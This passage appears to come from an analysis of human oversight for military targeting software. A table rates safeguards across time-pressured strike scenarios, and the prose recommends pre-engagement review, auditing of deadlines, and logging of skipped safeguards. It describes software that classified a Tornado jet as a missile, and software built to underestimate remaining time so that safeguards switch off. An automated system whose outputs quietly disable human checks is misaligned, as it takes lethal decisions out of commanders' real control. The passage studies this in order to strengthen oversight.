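| Measure | Planned strike, with hours or days | Fleeting target, with minutes | Missile defence, with seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival explanations and options | Works | Works if limited to those that could change the decision | Fails |
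| Expiry dates for old entries | Works | Helps with fixed sites nearby, not with the moving target | Little use |
| Separate finder and authoriser | Works | Works if the second person is on duty and has another source | Fails |
| Judgment before score | Works | Works for a few cases at a time | Fails |
| One-sentence reason | Works, but can become routine | Likely to become a formula | Fails |
| Several framings; people frame first | Works | Only if done before the operation | Only if done during design and setup |
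| Procurement, training and testing | Done beforehand | Done beforehand | Done beforehand |

The most reliable measures are those that people complete before an engagement begins. A missile-defence crew has no time to consider other explanations for a radar track, but months earlier their command can ask what else might fit the software's criteria for a missile. Such a review might have caught the broad criteria that led the software to classify a descending Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile.

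A headquarters may also suspend the safeguards used during a review whenever time is short. If the software estimates how much time is left, a low estimate can then switch them off. A designer who counts every escaped target as a failure, but not every rushed decision, will tend to build software that underestimates the time left.

A system should therefore show the evidence for each deadline, and the headquarters should compare past deadlines with what happened. If the software predicted that 100 vehicles would leave within four minutes and 70 were still there after ten, officers have good reason to keep checking. When a commander decides to skip a safeguard, the log should record that decision under the commander's name, separately from the approval of the strike.
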